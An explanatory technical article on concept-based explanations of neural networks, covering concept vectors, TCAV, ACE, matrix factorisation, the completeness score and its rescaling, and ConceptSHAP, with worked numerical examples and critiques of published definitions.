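# Completeness scores and dissimilarity penalties in concept-based explanations of neural networks

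## Concepts as directions in a network's activations

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network does in terms of a few concepts, such as "stripes", "wheel" or "grass", rather than the thousands of numbers the network operates on. It belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of trained models intelligible to people. Many older methods in that field produce heat maps, which mark the pixels of an image that mattered for a prediction. A heat map shows where the important region is, but not whether its colour, its texture or the object in it made the difference. Concept-based methods try to identify which of these mattered. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) applied one such method to an image classifier and found that the most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys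 rather than the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected.

Most concept-based explanation methods treat a concept as a direction in the space of a network's activations. A completeness score measures how much of the network's accuracy one can recover from a set of these directions alone. A dissimilarity penalty pushes the directions to differ from one another while an algorithm searches for them.

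### Cutting a network at a layer

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in the numbers that the layer before it produced and puts out new ones. The activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for an input or for a part of it. Choosing one layer splits the network in two, and Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, write the split as

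f(x) = h(Φ(x)).

Here Φ turns the input x into activations, and h turns the activations into a probability for each class. Splitting the network this way leaves it unchanged, but lets an analyst replace Φ(x), for instance with a version rebuilt from a few concepts, and run h on the replacement to see whether the prediction stays the same.

In image classifiers, the layer is often convolutional, meaning it applies the same operation at every position of the image and produces a grid of vectors. Yeh and colleagues use VGG-16 as an example, an image classifier whose fifth convolutional stage outputs a block of 7 × 7 × 512 numbers for a 224 × 224 pixel image. They treat this block as 49 activations of 512 numbers each, one per patch of the image. The patches can overlap because each position in the grid draws on a wide region of the image. If a network does not process its input in parts, the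 whole input counts as a single patch.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, instead flatten a convolutional layer into one long vector, which for the VGG-16 layer would have 25,088 entries. A direction in that larger space describes a whole image, including positions, whereas a direction in the 512-dimensional space describes a patch regardless of where it is in the image. The same 512-dimensional vector can therefore pick out stripes in both the top left corner and the bottom right.

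The analyst chooses the layer at which to cut the network. Lower layers respond mostly to edges and textures and higher layers to parts of objects, so Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, work at the last convolutional layer. Yeh and colleagues start from the layer closest to the prediction and move back until they reach one that suits the user. Each explanation concerns one layer, and cutting the network at another may yield different concepts.

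### Concept vectors and concept scores

Individual neurons, each of which is one entry of the activation, tend to respond to several unrelated things, so a concept generally doesn't have a neuron of its own. The usual assumption today is the linear representation hypothesis. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) state it in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* as the idea that networks encode many features as sparse linear combinations of a shared set of directions, where "sparse" means that only a few directions are active for any one input. Every method below depends to some degree on this working hypothesis.

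A concept vector is a unit-length direction in the activation space of one layer, taken to stand for a concept. The concept score is the dot product of an activation with that vector: multiply the two entry by entry and add up the results. Suppose that a layer has only three numbers per patch, and that a certain patch has the activation a = (2, 1, 2). Suppose also that someone has found three concept vectors, all of length 1:

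| Concept vector | Concept score of a | Cosine with a | Cosine with "stripes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| stripes = (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| grass = (0, 0, 1) | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2.0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| zebra hide = (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1.6 + 0.6 + 0 = 2.2 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. The patch has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so its cosine with "stripes" is 2.0 / 3 ≈ 0.67. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means that they are at right angles, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. Doubling the activation to (4, 2, 4) doubles every concept score but does not change the cosines. Yeh and colleagues first scale activations to unit length, so the dot product equals the cosine.

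Vectors at right angles are orthogonal, and their dot product is zero. "Stripes" and "grass" are orthogonal, so a patch can score high on one and zero on the other. "Stripes" and "zebra hide" are only about 16 degrees apart, so an activation that points exactly along "stripes" scores 0.96 on "zebra hide", even if the patch shows no zebra.

Orthogonality also affects what a concept score means. The best approximation of the patch's activation from "stripes" and "grass" is 2.0 × stripes + 2.0 × grass = (1.2, 1.6, 2), which is at distance 1 from the true activation. The weights in this sum are the concept scores. For "stripes" and "zebra hide", the scores are 2.0 and 2.2, but the best approximation has weights of −1.43 and 3.57, because the two vectors point in nearly the same direction and the weights compensate for counting their shared part twice.

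### Where concept vectors come from

Kim and colleagues' method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), starts from labelled examples. To find a direction for stripes, an analyst collects photographs of striped things, about 30 in some of their experiments, and a set of random photographs. She runs both sets through the network up to the chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and the concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to it, pointing towards the striped examples.

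The next step tests whether the concept matters for a class, say "zebra". For each zebra image, the method computes the rate at which the network's output for "zebra" would change if the activation moved a tiny step along the concept vector. This rate is the dot product of the vector with the gradient of the output. If the gradient in the three-number example were (1, 0.5, −1), a step towards "stripes" would raise the zebra output at a rate of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and a step towards "grass" would lower it at the same rate. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the rate is positive. If 80 of 100 zebra images have a positive rate for stripes, the score is 0.8, regardless of the size of the rates.

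A classifier will find some boundary even between two random sets of photographs, so a meaningless concept also gets a vector. Kim and colleagues guard against this by repeating the training, typically 500 times, with different random photographs. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. They also check what a vector has captured by sorting images by their cosine similarity to it. Among pictures of stripes, the three closest to a vector for "CEO" were pinstripes, which suggests the vector had captured the suits in the example photographs.

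TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thought of beforehand. Ghorbani and colleagues designed ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanations) to remove that limit. The algorithm takes 50 images of one class and cuts each into segments at three resolutions, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per image. It passes every segment through the network as though it were a full picture and groups the resulting activations into 25 clusters. It keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster, drops clusters that are too rare or too small, and ranks the rest by TCAV score. In a test with 30 participants and 15 questions per type of concept, people picked the odd image out of six correctly 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for concepts that humans had labelled. This suggests that the participants found ACE's clusters coherent.

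Zhang and colleagues objected that there is no way back from such clusters to a prediction. ACE discards the segments it does not use, and a segment either belongs to a concept or does not, with no degrees in between. They proposed matrix factorisation instead. Stack the activations of many patches as the rows of a matrix A, and look for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

A ≈ U Vᵀ.

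The columns of V are the concept vectors (not necessarily of unit length), and each row of U holds the weights used to combine them to rebuild one activation. One can then run h on the rebuilt activations and compare the result with the original output.

In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed that clustering fits the same formula and that the methods in use differ only in the constraints they place on U and V. They compared three of these methods on the last layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. Lower values are better in both columns.

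| Method | Constraint | Reconstruction error | Instability across subsets of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering (as in ACE) | one concept per activation | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | concept vectors orthogonal | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | no negative entries in U or V | 0.57 | 0.14 |

PCA reconstructs the activations best, but it returns rather different vectors when the data change. Fel and colleagues also doubt that PCA's orthogonal vectors suit the last layer when all the images come from one class, because the activations of a class lie close together there. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar order for fidelity to the network's predictions, with PCA first, NMF close behind and clustering last. They still preferred NMF, whose concepts did better when they tested interpretability with people.

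The sparse autoencoder, the most recent method of this family, rewrites activations as sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. The concepts it finds still depend on the researcher's choices. Rocchi and colleagues point out that many different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well, and that small changes in dictionary size or training can produce very different concepts with nearly the same error.

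### What a regulariser is

Where many solutions fit the data about equally well, something other than fit has to decide between them. A regulariser is a term added to the quantity that an algorithm optimises in order to favour solutions with some further property. The general form, for an algorithm that minimises a loss, is

total loss = error on the data + λ × penalty,

where λ is a constant, zero or larger, that sets how much the penalty counts. A standard case is the one in Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay*, where the penalty is the sum of the squared weights of a linear model. Suppose that one model has an error of 0.50 and the weights 3 and 4, and another an error of 0.60 and the weights 1 and 1. Their penalties are 25 and 2. With λ = 0 the model with the smaller error wins. With λ = 0.01 the totals are 0.75 and 0.62, and the model with the smaller weights wins although it fits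 the data less well.

λ in this formula is chosen by hand, not learned from the data, and it sets how much accuracy to give up for the property in question. A penalty is also weaker than a constraint. PCA requires every pair of concept vectors to be orthogonal, whereas a penalty on overlap allows two similar vectors to remain if together they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

### Are the concepts sufficient, and are they distinct?

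High TCAV scores show that each concept on a list is related to a prediction, but not that the concepts together account for it. Yeh and colleagues note that ten concepts may all have high TCAV scores and still explain very little of what the network does. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) write in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that several concepts may be mildly related to the output while the critical one remains undiscovered.

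Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 validation images, added the segments belonging to each concept in order of importance, and found that five concepts were enough to come "within 80% of the original accuracy". But this test alters the images, and an image with most of its segments missing is unlike anything in the training data, so an error may come from the unusual image rather than from a missing concept. The completeness score avoids this problem by using activations and leaving the images intact.

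A list of concepts can be sufficient without being distinct, because it can contain the same concept several times. Ghorbani and colleagues wanted the examples of a concept to resemble one another and to differ from those of other concepts. Even so, for one class ACE returned three concepts that all showed the surface of the ocean, one wavy, one calm and one shiny. All three had similarly high TCAV scores. Either the network represents these surfaces differently, or the clustering split a single "ocean" concept. Ghorbani and colleagues left this question for future work.

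A small angle between two vectors may mean that they represent the same concept or two concepts that have much in common. Kim and colleagues report that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have vectors that are "far from orthogonal", which they regard as natural and expected. A dissimilarity penalty acts only on the vectors, so it penalizes both cases.

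## How the completeness score is defined and computed

Yeh and colleagues test whether a set of concepts is sufficient by reducing each input to its concept scores, rebuilding the activations from those scores, and measuring how often the rest of the network still predicts the right class. The completeness score is this accuracy, rescaled so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means as accurate as the original network. It applies to any set of concept vectors in one layer, whether they come from TCAV, clustering or matrix factorisation.

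### From activations to concept scores

The computation first scales the activation of each patch to length 1 and takes its dot product with each of the m concept vectors. The published paper then sets every dot product below a threshold β to zero. Yeh and colleagues reason that a large dot product means the patch is close to the concept, but differences among small ones carry no information, because any small value means only that the patch is not close. Next, the m resulting numbers for each patch are scaled to length 1. Joining them for all T patches gives the concept scores of the whole input, a vector of T × m numbers. For ten concepts and the 49 patches of the VGG-16 layer, this vector has 490 numbers, which replace the layer's 25,088 activation values.

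Here are three patches with the vectors "stripes" = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "grass" = (0, 0, 1) from the earlier example, and β = 0.2:

| Activation | Dot products (stripes, grass) | After the threshold | After the second scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 2) | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| (4, 8, 1) | 0.98, 0.11 | 0.98, 0 | 1, 0 |
| (5, 0, 0) | 0.60, 0 | 0.60, 0 | 1, 0 |

The second and third patches end up with identical scores, although one points almost exactly along "stripes" and the other is 53 degrees away from it. Yeh and colleagues give numerical stability as the reason for the second scaling, but it also removes information: only the proportions between the concepts survive. With a single concept, every patch above the threshold gets the score 1, and the score records merely whether the concept is present. (A patch with no dot product above the threshold would require dividing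 zero by zero, so an implementation has to leave it at zero.)

The definition varies somewhat between versions. In a preprint, Yeh and colleagues treat the thresholded dot product as proportional to the probability that a patch contains the concept. In their 2022 chapter, they omit both the threshold and the second scaling, so the concept scores are plain dot products and the second and third patches above can still be told apart. Two studies that both report "the completeness score" may therefore have given the network different amounts of information.

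### From concept scores back to a prediction

The second half of the network, h, cannot run on concept scores, because it expects activations. A reconstruction map g therefore turns the T × m scores back into T × d numbers, where d is the length of one patch's activation, and h computes class probabilities from these. Yeh and colleagues use a two-layer perceptron with 500 hidden units for g, that is, a small neural network with one intermediate layer. The weights of h stay fixed and only g learns. The completeness score is

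η = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_network − A_chance).

A_network is the original network's accuracy on a validation set, A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing, and A_concepts is the best accuracy that h reaches on rebuilt activations, over all choices of g. For example, if a network classifies images into ten equally common classes with an accuracy of 0.90, chance is 0.10. If the best g gives an accuracy of 0.74, the score is (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80. Without subtracting chance, the score would be 0.74 / 0.90 ≈ 0.82, and concepts that do no better than guessing would score 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 0.11 instead of 0.

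The formula can also be used to convert a published completeness score back into an accuracy. For a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.9, Yeh and colleagues reported a completeness of 0.97 with four concepts. If chance accuracy is 0.5, the four concepts recovered an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 ≈ 0.89, about one percentage point below the network's. The network was convolutional and had only four layers, making it far simpler than current language models, so this example is more useful for illustrating the formula than for judging networks in use today.

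Gradient descent cannot maximise accuracy directly, because a tiny change in a weight usually changes no predictions. In practice, g is trained to minimise the cross-entropy, a smooth loss that falls as the probability of the correct class rises. The score is based on the accuracy of one trained g, which better training might have raised, so a low score can reflect poor training as well as missing concepts.

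"The best accuracy over all g" needs a restriction that the formula does not contain. If g could be any function, it could look up each vector of concept scores and return an activation that h assigns to the most common class among inputs with those scores. The network would then hardly matter, since h would only need to have some activation for each class. On a finite validation set in which no two images share the same scores, such a g would get every label right, even with randomly drawn concept vectors. Yeh and colleagues prefer running h on rebuilt activations to training a new classifier on the concept scores, because the score then takes account of the given network's architecture and weights, and because training g alone takes less computation. The score reflects the given network only to the extent that g is limited. A perceptron with 500 hidden units limits g only loosely, since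 for ten concepts on the VGG-16 layer it would have about 12.8 million weights if it mapped all patches at once, as in the definition.

### Concept scores as a sufficient statistic

The completeness score is based on the assumption that the concept scores of a complete set are a sufficient statistic for the network's prediction. A summary of some data is sufficient for an unknown quantity if someone who knows the summary can learn nothing more about the quantity from the full data. For example, if someone tosses a coin ten times to estimate its bias, the number of heads is sufficient as long as the tosses are independent, because their order adds no information about the bias. Sufficiency is always relative to a particular question, so the number of heads is not sufficient for checking whether the tosses are independent, which requires knowing their order.

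For a completeness score, the full data are the input, the summary is the vector of concept scores v(x), and the question is what the network predicts. If the scores are sufficient, then some map g must exist for which

h(g(v(x))) ≈ f(x).

In their 2022 chapter, Yeh and colleagues write that if no such map exists, the network is probably using information that the concepts do not capture. They suggest that a user who has labelled some concepts and gets a low score should try labelling more.

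If g exactly reproduces the class probabilities that the network outputs, h is as accurate on the rebuilt activations as on the original ones, and the score is at least 1. But a score of 1 does not imply that g reproduces these probabilities, because the score depends only on whether the most probable class is the correct one.

### The exclusive-or example

Yeh and colleagues use the exclusive or (XOR) to show why a list of concepts needs a joint measure. The XOR of several bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Take three bits, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and independently of the others, and a network that computes their XOR without error. The layer is the input itself, and the concept vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) each pick out one bit. Someone who has only the first two concepts faces this situation:

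| First bit | Second bit | Output if the third bit is 0 | Output if the third bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row the two outputs are equally likely, so the best possible accuracy is 0.5, the same as chance. The completeness score of the two concepts is therefore (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0. Any other pair, and each concept alone, also scores 0. All three concepts together determine the output, so they score (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1. The score therefore applies to the set as a whole, and dividing it among the concepts requires another rule. Yeh and colleagues propose ConceptSHAP for this.

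TCAV would miss all three concepts when the output is their XOR. The inputs with output 1 are 100, 010, 001 and 111. If one interpolates the XOR smoothly between 0 and 1, a small increase in the first bit raises the output at 100 and 111 and lowers it at 010 and 001. The output rises for half of these inputs, so the TCAV score is 0.5, which Kim and colleagues treat as no effect.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Yeh and colleagues' paper considered the example closer to pathological than typical, because a subset of concepts usually carries partial information. The reviewer also worried that an algorithm that improves its concepts gradually would have little to guide it if two of the three concepts contribute nothing without the third. The reviewer marked the point as addressed after the authors responded. The example correctly shows what the formula measures, but not how scores typically grow as concepts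 are added.

### Correct labels and agreement with the network

Both accuracies in the formula measure agreement with the true label, not agreement between the network and the surrogate, which here consists of the concept scores, g, and h.

The score can exceed 1. Because g is trained on the true labels, it can reconstruct the activation of an image that the network misclassifies so that h classifies the image correctly. In the example with ten classes, a surrogate with an accuracy of 0.93 would score 0.83 / 0.80 ≈ 1.04, and a perfect one would score 1.125. Such a surrogate is more accurate than the network it is meant to explain, so it cannot be a faithful copy.

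The score can also equal 1 when the surrogate and the network classify images differently. Suppose each classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, but their errors fall on different images. The score is then 1, yet they disagree on 200 images. In the earlier example with a score of 0.80, the surrogate classifies 740 images correctly and the network 900. The two may agree on as few as 640 images, if their errors never coincide, or as many as 840, if the surrogate repeats every error of the network.

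Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, avoid both problems by replacing the true label with the network's own prediction. They give the example of a model that decides on loans, where whether the borrower later repaid is irrelevant to how much the borrower's profession influenced the model. Measured against its own predictions, the network has an accuracy of 1 by definition, so the formula becomes (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance). For the two classifiers that disagree on 200 of 1,000 images, it gives (0.80 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.78 instead of 1. This version suits claims about what the network computes. True labels are the right target for measuring how well the concepts explain the data, and Yeh and colleagues have a separate variant for that, which replaces both halves of the network with functions that return their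 input unchanged and the prediction with the label.

### A closed form for one binary concept

In the simplest case one can calculate the score without training g. Feng and colleagues consider a single concept c that is either present (+1) or absent (−1), and a network h that answers either yes (+1) or no (−1). They prove that the best recoverable accuracy, before any rescaling, is

A_concepts = ½ + ½ × ( |E[h | c = 1]| × P(c = 1) + |E[h | c = −1]| × P(c = −1) ),

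where E[h | c = 1] is the average answer on inputs with the concept. The proof takes only a few steps. The surrogate receives one of two values and so can give at most two different answers, one for each. Its best answer for inputs with the concept is the one that the network gives most often on them, and likewise for inputs without it. Adding up the inputs on which these two answers are right gives the accuracy, and writing "the larger of the two shares" as an absolute value gives the formula.

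Suppose that 20% of the images show stripes, and that the network outputs "zebra" for 90% of these and for 5% of the rest. Counting "zebra" as 1 and "no zebra" as −1, the average outputs are 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for images with stripes and 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9 for the others. The formula gives ½ + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.94. This equals the share of images on which the network's output matches the rule "zebra if there are stripes, otherwise no zebra", which is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.94. With chance at 0.5, the completeness score is (0.94 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.88. Because the formula uses absolute values, a concept that reliably rules out a class counts as much as one that reliably indicates it.

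The score in this example also depends heavily on the value used for chance. The network predicts "no zebra" for 78% of all images, so a surrogate that uses no concepts could match it on 78% by always answering no. If chance is set at 0.5, that surrogate scores (0.78 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.56. With 0.78 as the baseline, it scores 0 and the stripes score (0.94 − 0.78) / 0.22 ≈ 0.73. Yeh and colleagues subtract the accuracy of "random prediction" to set the lower end of the scale at 0, but with unequal classes this requires subtracting the accuracy of the best constant answer.

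Feng and colleagues use the result to distinguish completeness from TCAV. They interpret completeness as measuring whether a concept is sufficient for a prediction, and TCAV as measuring whether it is necessary, which roughly means how regularly the concept is present when the network predicts the class. In the example, 82% of the images that the network classifies as zebras have stripes. Their proof for TCAV covers a version that averages the rates of change instead of counting the positive ones. It applies at the last layer of a network and requires a strict condition on the network's decision threshold.

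The closed form avoids training g, but it scales poorly. For m binary concepts, it requires finding the network's most frequent answer for each of the 2^m combinations of concept values. Twenty concepts have more than a million combinations, and most validation sets would contain at most one example of each.

### Several labels and single classes

Some networks assign several labels to one input, such as "beach", "dog" and "sunset". For these, Yeh and colleagues treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question and replace the accuracy with the share of correct answers. Constant answers can also score well here. In their synthetic data set, where an image may contain any of 15 shapes, one label is true if at least one of three specific shapes is present. Each shape appears with probability one half, so the label is true for 7 of 8 images, and always answering yes is right 87.5% of the time.

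The preprint also defines a score for a single class. Yeh and colleagues keep the g that they trained for all classes, measure the surrogate's accuracy on the images of class j only, subtract the chance accuracy for that class, and divide by the same denominator as before. Because the denominator is the same for every class, the class scores add up to the overall score when one weights them by the size of the classes. Take a network with two classes, an overall accuracy of 0.90 and a chance level of 0.50:

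| Class | Share of images | Network accuracy | Recovered accuracy | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.45 / 0.40 = 1.125 |
| B | 40% | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 |
| Both | 100% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.31 / 0.40 = 0.775 |

The weighted sum is 0.6 × 1.125 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.775, as expected. But class scores that add up this way do not measure the share of each class's accuracy that the concepts recover. Class A scores above 1 even though the surrogate is less accurate on it than the network, because the denominator comes from both classes and the network is less accurate on class B.

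### When principal components are the most complete concepts

PCA rebuilds activations with the smallest squared error that m vectors allow. Rebuilding activations is also part of the completeness score, so one might expect PCA to maximise it. Yeh and colleagues prove that it does maximise a version of the score that uses squared error in place of accuracy, if all of the following hold:

- h preserves distances, so that two activations are as far apart as the outputs that h computes from them;
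- the network already gives probability 1 to the correct class for every validation example;
- the input counts as a single patch, and the concept scores are plain dot products without a threshold;
- g is linear.

The proof extends this property of PCA to the network's outputs. Since h preserves distances, the principal components also minimize the distance between the original and rebuilt outputs. The original outputs equal the labels, so the principal components also minimize the distance between the rebuilt outputs and the labels. Finally, the best linear g is the projection that PCA uses.

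Yeh and colleagues call these assumptions extremely stringent, and the first two together are stricter than they look. The distance between the outputs for two images of the same class would be zero, so their activations would have to be identical too, and every class would be a single point in activation space. Yeh and colleagues include the proposition only to show that the score and PCA share the idea of losing as little as possible when reducing many numbers to a few.

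Concept vectors can reconstruct activations accurately and still have a low completeness score. Suppose that activations have two entries, the first either 10 or −10 and the second either 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and that h depends only on the sign of the second. If PCA is limited to one vector, it selects the first entry, which accounts for nearly all of the variation. The reconstructed activations are close to the originals but contain no information about the class, so the completeness score is 0. Selecting the second entry instead would give a much larger reconstruction error but a completeness score of 1. Real networks are less extreme, but Yeh and colleagues point out that later layers can turn a small error in the activations into a large difference in the output. The reconstruction errors that Fel and colleagues used to compare PCA with clustering and NMF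 are therefore not a substitute for completeness scores.

### Choices that the formula leaves open

The NeurIPS reviewers of Yeh and colleagues' paper noticed how many choices the score leaves to the analyst. One listed the architecture of g, the number of concepts, the layer, the threshold β and the weights of the regulariser used to find the concepts, and complained that the paper examined only the last of these carefully. The reviewer called leaving the choice of layer to the user's satisfaction "extremely subjective and hardly quantitative". Another reviewer wanted a test of how the results vary with the layer. After the authors responded, the first reviewer found the answers convincing, asked for them to be added to the paper and changed the paper's rating, while the second considered the concern about the method's generality only partly addressed. The meta-review recommended acceptance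 and described the initial doubts as convincingly addressed.

Yeh and colleagues set the threshold β to 0.2 for synthetic images, 0.3 for film reviews and 0 for photographs of animals. On the synthetic images, the score stayed above 0.93 for every β between 0 and 0.3, which suggests that the choice of threshold in that range matters little, at least for one simple data set with known concepts. At the value used for the photographs, the threshold removes only negative dot products.

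If the best g could always be found, adding a concept would never lower the score, because g could ignore it. A longer list can therefore score higher without containing better concepts, so only lists of equal length can be compared fairly. The effects of the layer and the form of g are harder to predict. A more flexible g can compensate for concepts that carry the information in an awkward form, and at a layer close to the output a few directions may be enough, because the network has already done most of its processing. A completeness score means little unless it is reported with the layer, the form of g, the threshold and the number of concepts.

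### The score in graph networks

Later work has simplified the computation but kept the name "completeness score". *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) adapted concept-based explanations to graph neural networks, which operate on points, called nodes, and the links between them. The nodes might be the atoms of a molecule or the participants in an online discussion. The network updates each node's activation with information from its neighbours. GCExplainer takes the activations after the last update, groups them with k-means clustering, and treats each cluster as a concept. A user then looks at the surroundings of some nodes in a cluster to see what they have in common.

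Their completeness score is the test accuracy of a decision tree, a classifier made of successive yes-or-no questions, that predicts the true label from the cluster. There are no dot products and no threshold. There is also no g, and the rest of the network does not run. Nor do Magister and colleagues subtract chance or divide by the network's accuracy. The last column of this table applies that rescaling to their figures, with chance set at one divided by the number of classes:

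| Data set | Classes | Accuracy of the tree, reported as completeness | Accuracy of the network | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 4 | 0.964 | 0.956 | 1.01 |
| BA-Community | 8 | 0.678 | 0.990 | 0.64 |
| Tree-Cycles | 2 | 0.949 | 0.955 | 0.99 |
| Mutagenicity | 2 | 0.713 | 0.869 | 0.58 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 2 | 0.967 | 0.899 | 1.17 |

The first three are artificial graphs, Mutagenicity consists of molecules, and REDDIT-BINARY consists of discussion threads. On Mutagenicity, the concepts recover only 58% of the network's accuracy above the roughly 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. Magister and colleagues' conclusion that the concepts describe 71.3% of the data set does not account for this baseline. The score also depends on the number of clusters. On BA-Shapes, it was 0.810 with five clusters, 0.964 with ten and 0.956 with fifteen. The score can fall slightly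 between ten and fifteen because k-means draws new boundaries instead of adding five clusters to the old ten.

Magister and colleagues take a score close to the network's accuracy as a sign that the concepts represent the network's reasoning well. Their method supports only the weaker conclusion that the clusters contain about as much information about the true label as the network uses. The tree's accuracy is 6.8 percentage points higher than the network's on the discussion threads, and on BA-Grid, another artificial data set, it is 1.000 compared with the network's 0.952. If the tree and the network were tested on the same examples, they must disagree on at least 6.8% of the threads and 4.8% of the BA-Grid nodes.

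## Dividing the score among the concepts

Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide a completeness score among the concepts. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for splitting a team's earnings when each member's contribution depends on who else takes part. Here, the concepts are the members, the completeness score η is the team's earnings, and each concept's share is its ConceptSHAP value.

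### Averaging over every order

Suppose that an analyst starts with an empty list, adds the concepts one at a time, and notes how much the completeness score rises with each. The rise depends on which concepts are already on the list, so she repeats the exercise for every possible order. The ConceptSHAP value of a concept is its average rise over all orders. For concept c_i in a list of m concepts,

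s_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ η(S ∪ {c_i}) − η(S) ].

S runs over all subsets of the list that leave out c_i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of concepts in S. The first bracket is the share of the m! orders in which exactly the members of S come before c_i. The second is the rise in the completeness score when c_i joins S. With three concepts, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S that contains just one of the other two concepts, and 1/3 when S contains both.

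### The four axioms

Yeh and colleagues choose this rule because no other satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the values of all the concepts add up to the completeness score of the full list.
- Symmetry: if two concepts raise the score equally whichever other concepts are present, they get the same value.
- Dummy: a concept that never changes the score gets 0.
- Additivity: if one adds two scores together, each concept's value for the sum is the sum of its values for the two.

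Only one rule satisfies these axioms. If a score equals a fixed amount when all the concepts in a group are present and 0 otherwise, the dummy axiom gives 0 to every concept outside the group, symmetry gives the members equal shares, and efficiency makes the shares add up to the fixed amount. For a group of three and an amount of 0.6, each member gets 0.2. Any completeness score that is 0 when no concepts are present is a sum of such simple scores, some with negative amounts. By additivity, each concept's share of the completeness score is the sum of its shares of the simple scores.

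Efficiency in this form requires an empty list to score 0, but an empty list can score more when the classes are unequal. In the earlier zebra example with chance at 0.5, a constant answer scored 0.56 and "stripes" scored 0.88, so the formula would give "stripes" only the difference, 0.32.

### Duplicates and partners

Take two concept vectors that are copies of each other. Either one alone scores 0.8, and so do both together. Whichever joins first adds 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each gets (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4. Now take two bits and a network that computes their XOR. Either bit alone scores 0 and both together score 1. Whichever joins first adds nothing and the other adds 1, so each gets (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. The table adds a pair of concepts that contribute independently:

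| Pair | Either alone | Both | ConceptSHAP of each | Loss if one is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| XOR partners | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Independent contributions | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A middling value may therefore belong to a redundant copy, an indispensable partner, or a concept that makes a moderate contribution of its own. An analyst who wants to shorten the list could delete one of the copies without lowering the score, but deleting one of the XOR partners would reduce the score to zero. The last column, which uses the leave-one-out approach, distinguishes the three cases. Yeh and colleagues' 2022 chapter relates this approach to the concept causal effect, which is the change in the network's output when someone switches a concept on or off. Leave-one-out is also misleading, because it gives both copies 0 even though deleting both would lower the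 score.

Copies can also change the ranking of the concepts. Suppose "stripes" contributes 0.5 and "grass" contributes 0.3, independently of each other. If the list contains a second copy of "stripes", each copy gets 0.25 and "grass" ranks first with 0.3, even though neither the network nor the completeness of the list has changed. Yeh and colleagues removed near-identical vectors before they calculated ConceptSHAP for a network that classifies photographs of animals. Vectors that overlap only partly are harder to handle, because they share part of their credit and there is no simple rule for which one to remove.

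The second scaling in the published definition can make concepts seem to depend on each other when they don't, because it reduces a single concept's score to whether the concept is present or absent. If two concepts are above the threshold in every patch, each alone carries no information, so adding it to an empty list doesn't raise the completeness score, even if its original dot product would have predicted the class well. Using both concepts recovers the ratio of their dot products, and ConceptSHAP divides any contribution from that ratio equally between them.

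### Values for a single class

A concept can matter for some classes and not for others. Yeh and colleagues calculate a concept's value for each class by putting that class's completeness score into the same formula. Because the formula is additive, the class values, weighted by class size, add up to the overall value. If 60% of the images belong to class A and 40% to class B, and "stripes" has a value of 0.50 for A and −0.10 for B, its overall value is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26. Class values can be negative because g maximises accuracy over all classes together. With an extra concept available, the best g may make fewer errors on A but more on B.

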